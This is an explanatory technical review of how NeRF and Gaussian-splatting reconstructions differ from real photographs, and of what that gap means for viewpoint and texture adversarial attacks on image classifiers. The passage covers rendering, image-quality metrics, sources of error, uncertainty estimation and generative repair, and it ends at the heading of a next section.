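# The reality gap between real objects and their neural radiance field reconstructions, and its effect on adversarial attacks

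## How photographs become a 3D model, and how the model is used to search for failures

A radiance field is a 3D model that gives a density and a colour at every point of a scene, so a computer can show the scene from viewpoints where no photograph was taken. Researchers fit the model to ordinary photographs. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), introduced in 2020, a neural network stores the densities and colours. A newer type, 3D Gaussian splatting, stores them in a large collection of soft, coloured ellipsoids.

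Both types are also used to study how reliably computers recognise objects. An image classifier that labels a chair correctly in ordinary photographs may fail when the camera looks down on it steeply, or when the chair has an unusual pattern. Photographing every angle and pattern would take too long, so researchers build a radiance field of the chair and have a program search images computed from it for ones the classifier gets wrong. These images, called renders, never quite match the photographs a real camera would take from the same places. This difference, the reality gap, makes the findings uncertain, because the classifier may fail on a render but recognise the real chair, or fail on the real chair at an angle where it recognised the render.

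### From photographs to a render

To model a rocking chair, for example, someone first walks around it taking photographs. *NeRF* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a review since extended to cover work up to 2025, describes the sets of photographs that researchers commonly use as tests. Some have 20 to 30 phone pictures taken from the front, and others have 120 to 300 photographs taken in a full circle around the main object.

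The fitting program also needs the camera's position and orientation, called its pose, for each photograph. Structure-from-motion software, usually COLMAP, matches small details that appear in several photographs and solves for the camera poses and the details' 3D positions together. The poses are therefore estimates, and the basic methods keep them fixed during fitting.

Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, the paper that introduced the method, train a separate network for each scene. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a density and a colour. Density depends on the point alone, because the chair has the same shape from every side. Colour depends on the direction too, because a highlight on varnished wood moves as the viewer moves. To compute one pixel of a render, the program sends a ray from the camera through that pixel, evaluates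 the network at $N$ points along the ray, and adds up the colours:

$$\hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\bigl(1-\exp(-\sigma_i\delta_i)\bigr)\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad T_i=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\sigma_j\delta_j\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat{C}(\mathbf{r})$ is the colour of the pixel for the ray $\mathbf{r}$, $\sigma_i$ is the density at the $i$-th point, $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the colour there in the direction of the ray, and $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point. The factor $1-\exp(-\sigma_i\delta_i)$ is the opacity of that stretch of the ray, which is zero in empty air and close to one in solid wood. The transmittance $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point $i$. If $\sigma_i\delta_i$ is 5 where the ray meets the backrest, the opacity there is 0.993, and everything behind the backrest supplies less than 1% of the pixel's colour. A faint patch with $\sigma_i\delta_i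 = 0.1$ in front of the chair, even if it matches no real object, would supply almost a tenth of the colour.

Every step of this sum is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each network weight would alter each pixel. It repeatedly renders pixels from the poses of the photographs, adds up the squared differences from the photographed pixels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The program's only information about the chair comes from the photographs and their poses. Where many photographs show the same part of the chair, few combinations of density and colour will reproduce them all. If no photograph shows the underside of the seat, the error is the same whatever colour the network returns there.

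3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene without a neural network. In *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) start from the sparse points that structure-from-motion produces and place a 3D Gaussian, a fuzzy ellipsoid that fades outwards from its centre, at each one. Each Gaussian has a position, an opacity, a colour, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation. To render an image, the program projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a flat, blurred spot, sorts the spots by depth, and blends them from front to back: $C=\sum_i \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of the $i$-th spot at that pixel. This is the NeRF sum with $\alpha_i$ in place of $1-\exp(-\sigma_i\delta_i)$ and the product in place of $T_i$. A Gaussian's colour varies with the viewing angle through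 spherical harmonics, a fixed family of smooth functions over all directions. The program stores a weight for each function and adds up the weighted functions for the viewing direction. The lowest function is constant and gives the base colour, and higher bands add finer variation (four bands in all, or 16 weights per colour channel). During fitting the program also clones, splits and deletes Gaussians, and a finished scene holds between one and five million of them. Kerbl and colleagues found that fitting can produce completely wrong base colours when the photographs miss some angles, so they fit the base colour first and add the other bands one at a time.

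Gaussians are useful for a search mainly because they render quickly. On a standard set of real scenes, Kerbl and colleagues report 134 renders per second for their method and 0.06 for Mip-NeRF 360, the NeRF variant with the best image quality at the time, with similar fidelity. At those rates, a search that needs 5,000 renders takes less than 40 seconds with Gaussians and about 23 hours with Mip-NeRF 360. However, Gaussians need more storage, 734 megabytes compared with 8.6 for Mip-NeRF 360. According to Gao and colleagues, Gaussian splatting has since become the dominant method for rendering new views, while NeRFs are still used for narrower purposes.

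### The search and the attack

With a radiance field of the chair in hand, the program picks a camera pose $v$, computes the render $R(v)$, and passes it to the recognition model $f$. It records the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label $y$. Then it moves on to other poses, at random or along an estimated gradient, looking for

$$v^{*}=\arg\max_{v}\; L\bigl(f(R(v)),\,y\bigr)$$

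In the last step, someone photographs the real chair from $v^{*}$ and checks whether the model also fails on that photograph. If it does, the attack has achieved physical transfer.

The images this search finds are adversarial examples in a broad sense. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) coined the term for test images with a perturbation too small to see but calculated to change a network's prediction. Researchers now also use it for other inputs constructed or selected to make a model fail. A view of a chair from an odd angle can qualify, even if nobody has altered the chair or the image.

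The search can vary either the viewpoint or the object. A viewpoint attack changes only the camera pose, which takes at most six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. A texture or shape attack changes the object itself, as TT3D does with reconstructed objects, and a texture alone can have many thousands of adjustable values. Testing a viewpoint on the real object only requires placing a camera, whereas a texture must first be printed or painted, which adds the printer's errors to the reality gap. Neither attack interferes with the reconstruction process. *NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does, by adding imperceptible perturbations to the source photographs so that the radiance field itself comes out wrong.

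An altered object is of little use to an attacker if it works from a single camera position. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, met this difficulty with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack for its average effect over many random conditions:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Bigl[\log P\bigl(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x')\bigr)-\lambda\, d\bigl(t(x'),t(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

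Here $x$ is the original texture and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution $T$; for 3D objects, it renders the textured object at a random pose, distance and lighting. $P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants, $d$ measures the visible change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that change counts. At each step the program averages over a batch of 40 renders and adjusts the texture. For objects meant for printing, Athalye and colleagues added camera noise, further lighting changes and printing errors to $T$, but these could only approximate physical conditions. The same limit applies to radiance fields, because averaging over poses and lights does not make an attack robust to rendering errors that recur in every sample.

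The attack success rate is the share of tested images or objects on which the model errs as the attack intends. The same test can give quite different rates depending on which errors count. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle with a texture optimised for the label "rifle" and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled 2 as a type of turtle. The success rate is 82% if the attack aims for "rifle" and 98% if it aims for any wrong label. For a baseball with a texture optimised for the label "espresso", the corresponding rates were 59% and 90%.

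On renders, the mean rate for the intended label was 83.4%, across 200 altered textures on ten 3D models. Comparing this with the turtle's 82% on photographs doesn't show how much success was lost between render and photograph, because the two figures cover different objects and the printed textures were optimised over a wider range of conditions. Measuring the loss would take renders and photographs of the same turtle at the same poses. The classifier was right on every photograph of the unaltered prints but on only 68.8% of the renders of the unaltered models, so an attack that sought any wrong label would have started with a success rate of about 31% on renders before anyone changed a texture.

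### Why researchers turned to radiance fields

The ten models in that experiment came from websites that offer 3D assets. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 hand-made models, mostly of vehicles and street furniture, and kept the best 30. They turned and shifted each object at random, and Inception-v3 labelled a median of only 3.09% of the renders correctly.

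They were also early to name the reality gap in this setting, and they checked for it. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the classifier was right 83.23% of the time, compared with 77.45% on photographs from ImageNet, the collection of labelled images on which it had trained. They also made 116 pairs, each with a web photograph and a render in a closely matching pose, and judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs if shown alone. These checks make gross defects in the models unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the failures, because the accuracy test used common views and the failures mostly occurred in other poses. The 83% is also somewhat inflated, because the same evaluation was used to choose the 30 models.

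A purchased 3D model of a school bus does not correspond to any particular bus, so when the classifier fails on a render of it, nobody can photograph the same bus in the same pose. Alcorn and colleagues searched the web for photographs of similar objects that the classifier got wrong, then reproduced those poses with their models. Athalye and colleagues manufactured the object to match the model, which is practical for a toy turtle but hardly practical for a bus. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) said they used NeRFs in *ViewFool* because purchased models lack this link to real objects.

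With a radiance field, the object exists first and the model is made from photographs of it, so anyone who doubts a finding can return to the object with a camera. But the quality of a radiance field varies from view to view, depending on the photographs used to build it. Hand-made models mostly lack this kind of error, because an artist's mesh has a definite surface on every side that the artist modelled.

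### Measuring the reality gap

Fix the lighting, the background and the camera settings. Let $I(v)$ be the photograph that a real camera takes of the object from pose $v$, and $R(v)$ the render from the same pose. The reality gap is the difference between them, pixel by pixel:

$$G(v)=I(v)-R(v)$$

The performance gap, which is separate from $G$, is the difference between a recognition model's results on renders and on the matching photographs. Every label can stay the same despite a large $G$, for instance when the images differ only in a blurred patch of lawn behind the chair. If a label barely outscored another, even a small $G$ can change it.

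Graphics researchers estimate $G$ from photographs that they keep out of the fit. Kerbl and colleagues set aside every eighth photograph, render the scene from its pose, and compare the two images. The oldest of the usual scores is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

MSE is the mean of the squared entries of $G$ over all pixels and colour channels, and MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. The Gaussian method's average of 27.21 decibels on real scenes corresponds to a typical error of about 11 levels out of 255. The attack by Fu and colleagues lowered the average on one set of scenes from 23.73 to 13.30 decibels, which raised the typical error from about 17 levels to 55. PSNR depends only on the total squared error, so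 a slight tint over the whole image and a false dark bar across the chair's backrest can have the same PSNR.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, usually 11 by 11 pixels, in average brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\bar{a}\,\bar{b}+k_1}{\bar{a}^2+\bar{b}^2+k_1}\times\frac{2\,s_{ab}+k_2}{s_a^2+s_b^2+k_2}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the mean pixel values of the two windows $a$ and $b$, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are their variances, $s_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern together. Identical windows score 1. Brightening a window uniformly barely lowers the score, but blurring it lowers the score considerably, even when the squared error is the same.

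Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compares the images inside a trained neural network:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{x}^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw})\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ are the network's normalised activations for the two images at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ is a set of weights fitted to human judgements. Lower LPIPS scores are better. Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even without the fitted weights, activations from three standard classifiers matched their answers 67% to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for squared error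 and for SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. LPIPS is therefore a better measure than squared error or SSIM of how different a render looks, including any blur. However, these human judgements don't establish whether a given recognition model will treat the render like the photograph.

All three scores need a matching photograph, taken from the same pose as the render. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for judging image generators, does not. It passes two whole collections of images through Inception-v3 and compares the statistics of the activations:

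$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the activations for the renders, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are the mean and covariance for the photographs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared distance, which people usually report. A lower value means the two collections are more alike. But if the renders show the chair from above and the photographs show it from the front, the distance reflects the change of viewpoint as well as rendering errors. It also can't be used to judge any single image.

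The photographs set aside for computing PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS come from the same walk round the chair as those used for fitting, under the same light and often from positions just between them. The search for failures can select any pose within its limits, and there is usually no photograph from the pose it selects. None of the three scores can be computed there until somebody goes back and photographs the chair from that pose.

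## Where renders differ from photographs, and which errors can be repaired

A render of the chair can be wrong because the photographs were flawed, because the 3D model fits them badly, or because the renderer leaves out part of what a real camera does. Researchers have good remedies for several of these errors, but much less success with views far from any camera position in the photographs. A search for failures may well select those views.

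### Errors from the capture

An error in an estimated camera pose shifts everything in that photograph. If the software places a camera a little too far to the left, its rays through a thin spindle in the chair's back miss the point where the other photographs' rays meet. The fitted model is a compromise between the photographs, so the render shows a blurred or doubled spindle. The usual remedy is to adjust the poses together with the model. *TrackGS* (2025) does this for Gaussian splatting and needs no poses from COLMAP. Such corrections reduce the inconsistencies between photographs but do not eliminate them (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Difix3D+*, 2025).

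Phones adjust their exposure as they move, so the same patch of the seat can be brighter in one photograph than in the next. A model can reproduce both brightnesses by adding a false tint that changes with viewing direction, or a faint haze in front of one camera, and either may spoil renders from other poses. To prevent this, many methods give each photograph an appearance embedding, a short list of adjustable numbers that accounts for its exposure and colour cast. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, tested a related method on recordings of cars that had driven the same streets at different times. On views from a new route through a junction, ordinary Gaussian splatting had a PSNR of 14.99 decibels, and a version that models each photograph's lighting separately reached 19.36. A new pose has no photograph of its own, so someone must choose its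 lighting, and a classifier's answer may depend on that choice. Constant lighting causes a different problem, because the fit stores shadows and highlights as if they were surface colour.

Movement during the capture also makes the photographs inconsistent with each other. If someone walks behind the chair, the model may contain a translucent ghost of that person. Researchers either give less weight to pixels that the model fits badly or, as Han and colleagues did, mask everything that could move.

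No fitting method can recover a surface that nobody photographed. Scanning apps such as Polycam and Luma therefore tell the user to circle the object three times, at a different height each time. *Nerfbusters* (Warburg, Weber et al., 2023) notes that this is tedious and that people may not follow the instructions well enough to get a clean result.

### Errors from the 3D model

Even perfect photographs with exact poses don't determine the chair's shape. With enough freedom in its directional colours, a radiance field can reproduce all the photographs on the wrong shape. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, call this the shape-radiance ambiguity and illustrate it with a sphere. Make the sphere opaque and everything else empty. For each pixel of each training photograph, follow its ray $\mathbf{r}$, with direction $\mathbf{d}$, to the point $\mathbf{x}$ where it meets the sphere,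 and copy the pixel's colour $I(\mathbf{r})$ to that point and direction:

$$\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{d})=I(\mathbf{r})$$

Each ray ends at the sphere, so the rendering sum equals $I(\mathbf{r})$ and the fitting error is zero whatever the object's real shape. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues fitted such a model to 50 synthetic images of a toy bulldozer. Its renders matched the training images very well but were badly wrong from new viewpoints.

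An ordinary NeRF rarely ends up with anything so extreme. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong shape needs colours that change abruptly with direction, which the network has difficulty representing. Before a coordinate $p$ enters the network, the program expands it into waves of increasing frequency, as Mildenhall and colleagues proposed:

$$\gamma(p)=\bigl(\sin(2^0\pi p),\cos(2^0\pi p),\ldots,\sin(2^{L-1}\pi p),\cos(2^{L-1}\pi p)\bigr)$$

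NeRF uses $L=10$ for position and $L=4$ for direction, so the highest frequency for position is 64 times the highest for direction. Direction also enters near the network's last layer, which leaves little capacity for complicated directional effects. To test whether this limit helps, Zhang, Riegler and colleagues trained a network that treats position and direction alike. Across three scenes, the average PSNR fell from 35.4 to 31.4 decibels on views between the training photographs, and from 30.3 to 25.9 on views outside their range.

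This protection is only partial. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) shows how one point on a false surface can match the colours recorded by three cameras whose rays actually end at three different points. In its NeRF reconstruction, the resulting errors were most visible on surfaces whose colour depends strongly on direction. *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) computes colours by formula from the density alone, so that flexible colours can't compensate for a wrong shape, and uses the result to correct the density. This improved the recovered density fields in their experiments.

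A NeRF's colours change only gradually with viewing direction, which protects it from the ambiguity but makes it worse at shiny objects. The reflection of a window in a varnished armrest, for example, appears and disappears within a few degrees, so a NeRF will smear it. According to *GANeRF* (Roessle, Müller and colleagues, 2023), reflective surfaces and surfaces with little texture can stay ambiguous even when the photographs cover the scene densely.

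Blur also comes from limited resolution. When someone photographs a chair outdoors from all sides, the model must represent both the chair and buildings a hundred metres away. A basic NeRF either cuts off the background or spreads its samples too thinly to show detail anywhere. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues put the background in a second network, whose inputs are each point's direction and $1/r$, where $r$ is its distance from the centre, so that even infinitely distant points have finite coordinates. This raised the average PSNR across eight scenes from 21.1 to 22.4 decibels.

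Aliasing is the opposite fault, in which fine detail turns into jagged edges or false patterns. A real pixel collects light from a small area of the scene, but NeRF sums along an infinitely thin ray. When the camera moves back, each pixel should average over a wider area, but the ray still samples a single line through it. Mip-NeRF, a variant that Roessle and colleagues describe, replaces the ray with a cone that widens with distance. Mip-Splatting addresses the same fault in Gaussian splatting.

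Floaters are false patches of density in empty space, and they form most easily in areas that few cameras cover. During training, a small blob just in front of one camera can reduce the error in that camera's photograph while barely affecting the others. From the side, the blob appears as a cloud or streak in mid-air. *Optimize the Unseen* (2024) reports that floaters are common across NeRF scenes, and that most datasets lack test cameras positioned to reveal them. One simple remedy is to penalise density at points that no training camera sees. In tests by Warburg and colleagues, this raised PSNR from 17.00 to 17.81 decibels.

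Transparent objects make floaters harder to remove because a NeRF represents both a glass vase and a faint floater as regions of low density. Warburg and colleagues' more elaborate cleaning method, which examines only small pieces of geometry, deleted a real vase along with the floaters.

### What the renderer leaves out of the camera

The rendering sum has no term for a lens or a sensor. A real photograph contains random sensor noise and may also contain lens flare from a lamp outside the frame or motion blur from an unsteady hand. A phone then sharpens the image, adjusts its colours and compresses it.

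Noise varies randomly between photographs, so it mostly averages out during fitting, and the render is cleaner than any of the photographs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 levels out of 255, even an exact render would reach a peak signal-to-noise ratio of only about 34 decibels against a real photograph. Motion blur in the source photographs is more harmful, because the camera shake isn't recorded separately and the model may reproduce the blur as a surface that lacks detail. Flare moves with the camera, so it can appear in the reconstruction as a directional tint or a floater.

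Noise, blur and compression are easy to add to a finished render. Athalye and colleagues, for example, included camera noise in their random transformations. But the altered render resembles a particular phone's photographs only if someone has measured that phone's noise and processing. Differences between cameras matter enough that Wu and colleagues chose cameras with similar image processing when they paired renders fitted to one camera with photographs from another.

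### Why views far from the photographs are worst

When the camera stands between two training positions, its rays cross parts of the chair that several photographs already constrain from nearly the same directions. In an extrapolated view, which lies outside the range of the photographs, some rays pass through points that no photograph showed, and the model has to supply colours for directions that the fit never tested. Floaters and wrong shapes that happened to look right in the training views look wrong from the new angle. *Bayes' Rays* (Goli, Reading and colleagues, 2023) describes a NeRF trained on 40 views of the front and back of a laptop. The model seemed to reproduce every training view perfectly, yet it had large errors of shape when seen from another angle.

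The standard test includes few such views, because almost every test photograph has training photographs on either side of it. Warburg and colleagues instead filmed 12 scenes twice with a handheld phone, trained on one video and tested on the other, scoring only regions that the training video had shown. The test views were on average 28.5 degrees of rotation from the nearest training view, further than in any of the four standard datasets they examined. Nerfacto, a widely used NeRF, reached 17.00 decibels, a typical error of about 36 levels out of 255. The same method trained on both videos reached 25.98 decibels, or about 13 levels. The comparison is not fair, because the second model had already fitted the test images, but it confirms that Nerfacto can represent these scenes once the photographs cover them.

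*SLAM&Render* (2025) reports a similar result for two Gaussian methods. Both did well on frames from the training path that were left out of training, but worse on frames from a separately recorded path. On the separate path, quality stopped improving after 7,000 fitting steps and then declined slightly.

Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, designed their comparison to rule out the possibility that distant test views are simply harder to render than nearby ones. For each scene they trained two models on equal numbers of photographs. They held out every eighth photograph for one model and the same number in a single block for the other, as if the photographer had skipped part of the circle. Across ten real scenes, Gaussian splatting averaged 27.16 decibels on the scattered photographs and 21.32 on the block, which almost doubles the typical error, from 11 levels to 22. Thirty-one photographs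 happened to fall in both held-out sets, and on these identical images and viewpoints the difference was still 5.81 decibels.

The table gives average PSNR from this experiment and from others that compare near and far views.

| Test | Method | Near the training views (dB) | Away from them (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, three scenes | NeRF | 35.4 | 30.3 |
| Jia and Appia, ten real scenes | Gaussian splatting | 27.2 | 21.3 |
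| Jia and Appia, nine of those scenes | Instant-NGP, a NeRF with a feature grid | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| Han and colleagues, neighbouring lane | Gaussian splatting | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Han and colleagues, sideways-facing cameras | Gaussian splatting | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Han and colleagues, new route through a junction | Gaussian splatting | 21.2 | 15.0 |

The scenes differ, so the rows can't be compared directly, but the drop is at least 3.7 decibels in every row. The driving tests by Han and colleagues are closer to real use than a held-out block, because the far views come from other lanes, cameras or journeys. They are also less controlled, because light and weather can change between journeys, although the researchers chose recordings that looked alike. They compared both pixels and image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. For Gaussian splatting on the new routes, the similarity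 between render and photograph fell from 0.70 near the training views to 0.48 away from them.

Test sets of city scenes can also miss errors because their views are too similar to the training views. *Leveraging NeRF-Rendered Images for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) uses a synthetic city whose supplied test cameras all stand 3 metres above the street and look straight ahead, like the training cameras. The original methods already did well on those views, so the researchers had to add cameras at 10 and 13 metres, with tilts of 25 and 30 degrees, to see any difficulty.

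Across Jia and Appia's 492 test images, PSNR fell as the angle to the nearest training view grew (correlation −0.58), and the trend held within every scene. That angle averaged 3.7 degrees for the scattered test views and 15.2 degrees for those in the block. A search over all directions around an object can easily include views more than 15 degrees from the nearest photograph, particularly if the photographer stayed at one height.

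Jia and Appia also switched off the directional colours in the Gaussian models, so that each Gaussian had only its base colour, and 62% of the drop remained. They attribute this part mainly to misplaced Gaussians, and the other 38% to colours that suit only the training directions. The split is approximate because directional colours can partly compensate for misplaced Gaussians. On three of nine scenes, the full directional colours gave worse results in the far views than simpler ones.

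Jia and Appia tried six changes to the fitting procedure, and the best gained only 0.09 to 0.17 decibels, compared with an average drop of 5.84. Adding photographs from the missing directions helped more. When they added a single photograph, choosing the one furthest from any training view worked better than a random choice on nine of ten scenes, by 0.60 decibels on average. Someone checking a suspicious view of the chair would therefore probably gain more from extra photographs from that side than from an improved fitting procedure.

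### Marking the regions that the photographs leave uncertain

An uncertainty estimate can indicate which parts of a render the photographs support before anyone takes more of them. Bayes' Rays, a method by Goli and colleagues, estimates how far each part of a trained NeRF could move without spoiling the match to the training photographs. The edge of the chair's seat can hardly move because many cameras see it from different sides, while the underside can move freely because none of them see it.

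The method lays a grid over the scene and lets each grid point shift the model around it by a small displacement. It then estimates the variance $\Sigma$ of the displacements that would leave the training views nearly unchanged:

$$\Sigma\approx\mathrm{diag}\Bigl(\frac{2}{R}\sum_{\mathbf{r}}J(\mathbf{r})^{\top}J(\mathbf{r})+2\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here $R$ is the number of training rays in the sample, $J(\mathbf{r})$ measures how much the colour of ray $\mathbf{r}$ changes as the grid points move, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that favours zero displacement. The variance is highest, at $1/(2\lambda)$, where no training ray passes, because $J$ is zero there. It is small where many rays cross a sharp edge, because the sum is large. The middle of a plain white wall also has a fairly high variance, because moving it changes few pixels. The calculation takes about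 90 seconds and uses the trained model and the camera poses, but not the photographs. The program can then render the uncertainty from any pose, like an extra colour channel.

On eight scenes, Goli and colleagues found that this uncertainty tracked depth errors much better than CF-NeRF, an earlier method, and almost as well as the variation among ten separately trained NeRFs. They chose depth because they consider colour error a poor guide to uncertainty. The map is therefore best used to find likely errors in shape, and a render can have the wrong colour even where the map shows low uncertainty. The map also misses errors caused by noise or by inconsistencies between photographs, such as changes in exposure.

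Deleting everything above an uncertainty threshold also removes many floaters. With this method, Goli and colleagues obtained about the same PSNR as Nerfbusters while keeping more of each image. It took 96 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for Nerfbusters.

FisherRF applies related mathematics to the parameters of the radiance field itself and also works with Gaussian splatting. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2024) explains the calculation. For each training view, the program measures how strongly the pixels depend on each parameter, then adds up the results. A new view scores highly if its pixels depend on parameters that the training views barely constrain. The formula needs only the model's derivatives, so the program can score a camera pose without a photograph taken there.

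Later work criticises FisherRF and offers alternatives. *Coverage Optimization for Camera View Selection* (2026) describes such estimates as computationally demanding and sensitive to noise in training. *PRIMU* (2025) records for each Gaussian the errors seen in the training views and how well those views covered it, then uses one or a few extra photographs to learn how these quantities predict the error of a render. On two datasets its predictions correlated better with the true error than FisherRF's did, although they were less accurate on scenes it had not learned from. *WarpRF* (2025) measures whether different views of the model agree with one another, and needs no training. Ewen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *These Magic Moments*, treat the rendering sum as an average and also calculate the spread around it. This spread is small for a ray that stops at a solid seat but can be large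 for one that passes through coloured haze.

Researchers built many of these tools to decide where to take the next photograph. In an indoor test in *A Test-Time Solver for Uncertainty-Aware 4D Novel View Synthesis* (2026), the most uncertain candidate view usually showed something that no earlier photograph covered. Starting with four photographs and adding four more chosen for their high uncertainty gave far more accurate renders than adding four at random. *VCURF* (2026) cautions that the view with the highest predicted error isn't always the most useful to add, since it may largely repeat what other photographs show. This matters less for an adversarial search, where the aim is to know whether a particular render is trustworthy.

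The angle to the nearest training view is a much easier check because it requires only the camera poses. Jia and Appia found that more complicated predictors did no better on their data. But the correlation is −0.58, so the angle accounts for only about a third of the variation in PSNR. It can identify risky poses, but a small angle doesn't guarantee an accurate render.

### Repairing renders with generative models

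An uncertainty map only marks doubtful regions. To correct them, researchers increasingly use generative models, which have learned from large datasets what surfaces or images usually look like.

Warburg and colleagues use one to repair shape. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into plausible examples, on small cubes cut from synthetic 3D objects. During fitting, their program takes cubes of density from the NeRF, and the diffusion model predicts which cells should be empty and which solid. An extra loss then moves the densities $\sigma_i$ towards that prediction:

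$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i m_i\sigma_i+(1-m_i)\max(w-\sigma_i,0)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a cell that should be empty and 0 for a solid one, and $w$ is the density above which a cell counts as solid. Together with the penalty on unseen space, this loss raised PSNR on the second camera path from 17.00 to 17.99 decibels and lowered LPIPS from 0.380 to 0.250. Most of the PSNR gain came from the penalty. The share of pixels scored fell from 90% to 63%, so part of the improvement comes from the cleaned model showing less of the scene. The method changes only density, so it doesn't invent surface colour.

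Roessle and colleagues train a second network on each scene to distinguish patches of renders from patches of photographs, and adjust the NeRF so that its patches look more like the photographs. A third network then cleans the render. On a set of large indoor scenes, the method almost halved LPIPS compared with Nerfacto and raised PSNR by 1.4 decibels. The cleaning network takes random numbers as part of its input, so it can produce different details from the same render.

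Difix3D+, by Wu and colleagues, repairs renders with SD-Turbo, a one-step image generator. They retrained it on 80,000 pairs of flawed renders and matching photographs to turn the renders into the photographs. The generator also receives the nearest training photograph as a reference. Difix3D+ moves the camera gradually from the training poses towards the new ones, repairs the renders along the way, adds them to the training images, and continues fitting the reconstruction. It then repairs each final render once more.

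On the Nerfbusters scenes, this raised Nerfacto's PSNR from 17.29 to 18.32 decibels and lowered its FID from 134.65 to 49.44. For Gaussian splatting, PSNR rose from 17.66 to 18.51 and FID fell from 113.84 to 41.77. Nerfacto's FID, which compares whole collections of images, fell by almost two thirds, while its typical pixel error fell only from about 35 to 31 on a 255-level scale. When Difix repaired only Nerfacto's finished renders and left the 3D model alone, FID fell almost as far, to 49.87, but PSNR rose by just 0.11 decibels. The repaired renders looked much more like photographs in general, but only slightly more like the photographs of those scenes.

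Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to invent fine detail, and sometimes larger areas, where the photographs provide little information. How much it invents depends on the strength of the repair. On a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, a setting of 600 removed the artefacts but changed the content of the image, and a setting of 10 left most artefacts in place, so they chose 200. Repairing each render separately also gave inconsistent results from neighbouring poses, which appear as flicker in a video. Feeding the repaired images back into the 3D model reduces the flicker, but it may also make an invented detail harder to notice, because the detail then looks similar from every side.

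Han and colleagues independently tested a different diffusion method, VEGS, which uses a diffusion model to guide Gaussian splatting in street scenes, and found mixed results. For cameras facing sideways, VEGS scored 23.33 decibels, well above the 19.53 of ordinary Gaussian splatting. It scored lower than ordinary splatting for a neighbouring lane (15.88 against 16.37) and for new routes through a junction (14.25 against 14.99). Han and colleagues conclude that neither diffusion models nor better geometry fundamentally solves the problem of large changes in view.

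In a robustness test, invented detail can matter more than a visible flaw. If nobody photographed the underside of the rocking chair, a model that has learned from many images of chairs may fill it with wooden slats, and a classifier may then recognise the render because of those slats. If the real underside is a bare board with a paper label, the repair has hidden a possible failure. The repair could also add a pattern that causes a failure the real chair would never cause. A person can see that a cloudy floater is an error, but would have no reason to suspect plausible slats. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a classifier gives the same answer on a repaired render as on the photograph, so none of their scores can be used to tell whether a repair changes the result of a robustness test.

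Repairing renders would also slow a search, though not prohibitively. Difix takes 76 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, which adds a little over six minutes to a search of 5,000 renders. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Goli and colleagues tried their tools in an adversarial search, and *ViewFool* (2022) predates both tools.

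## How recognition models respond to renders when there is no attack

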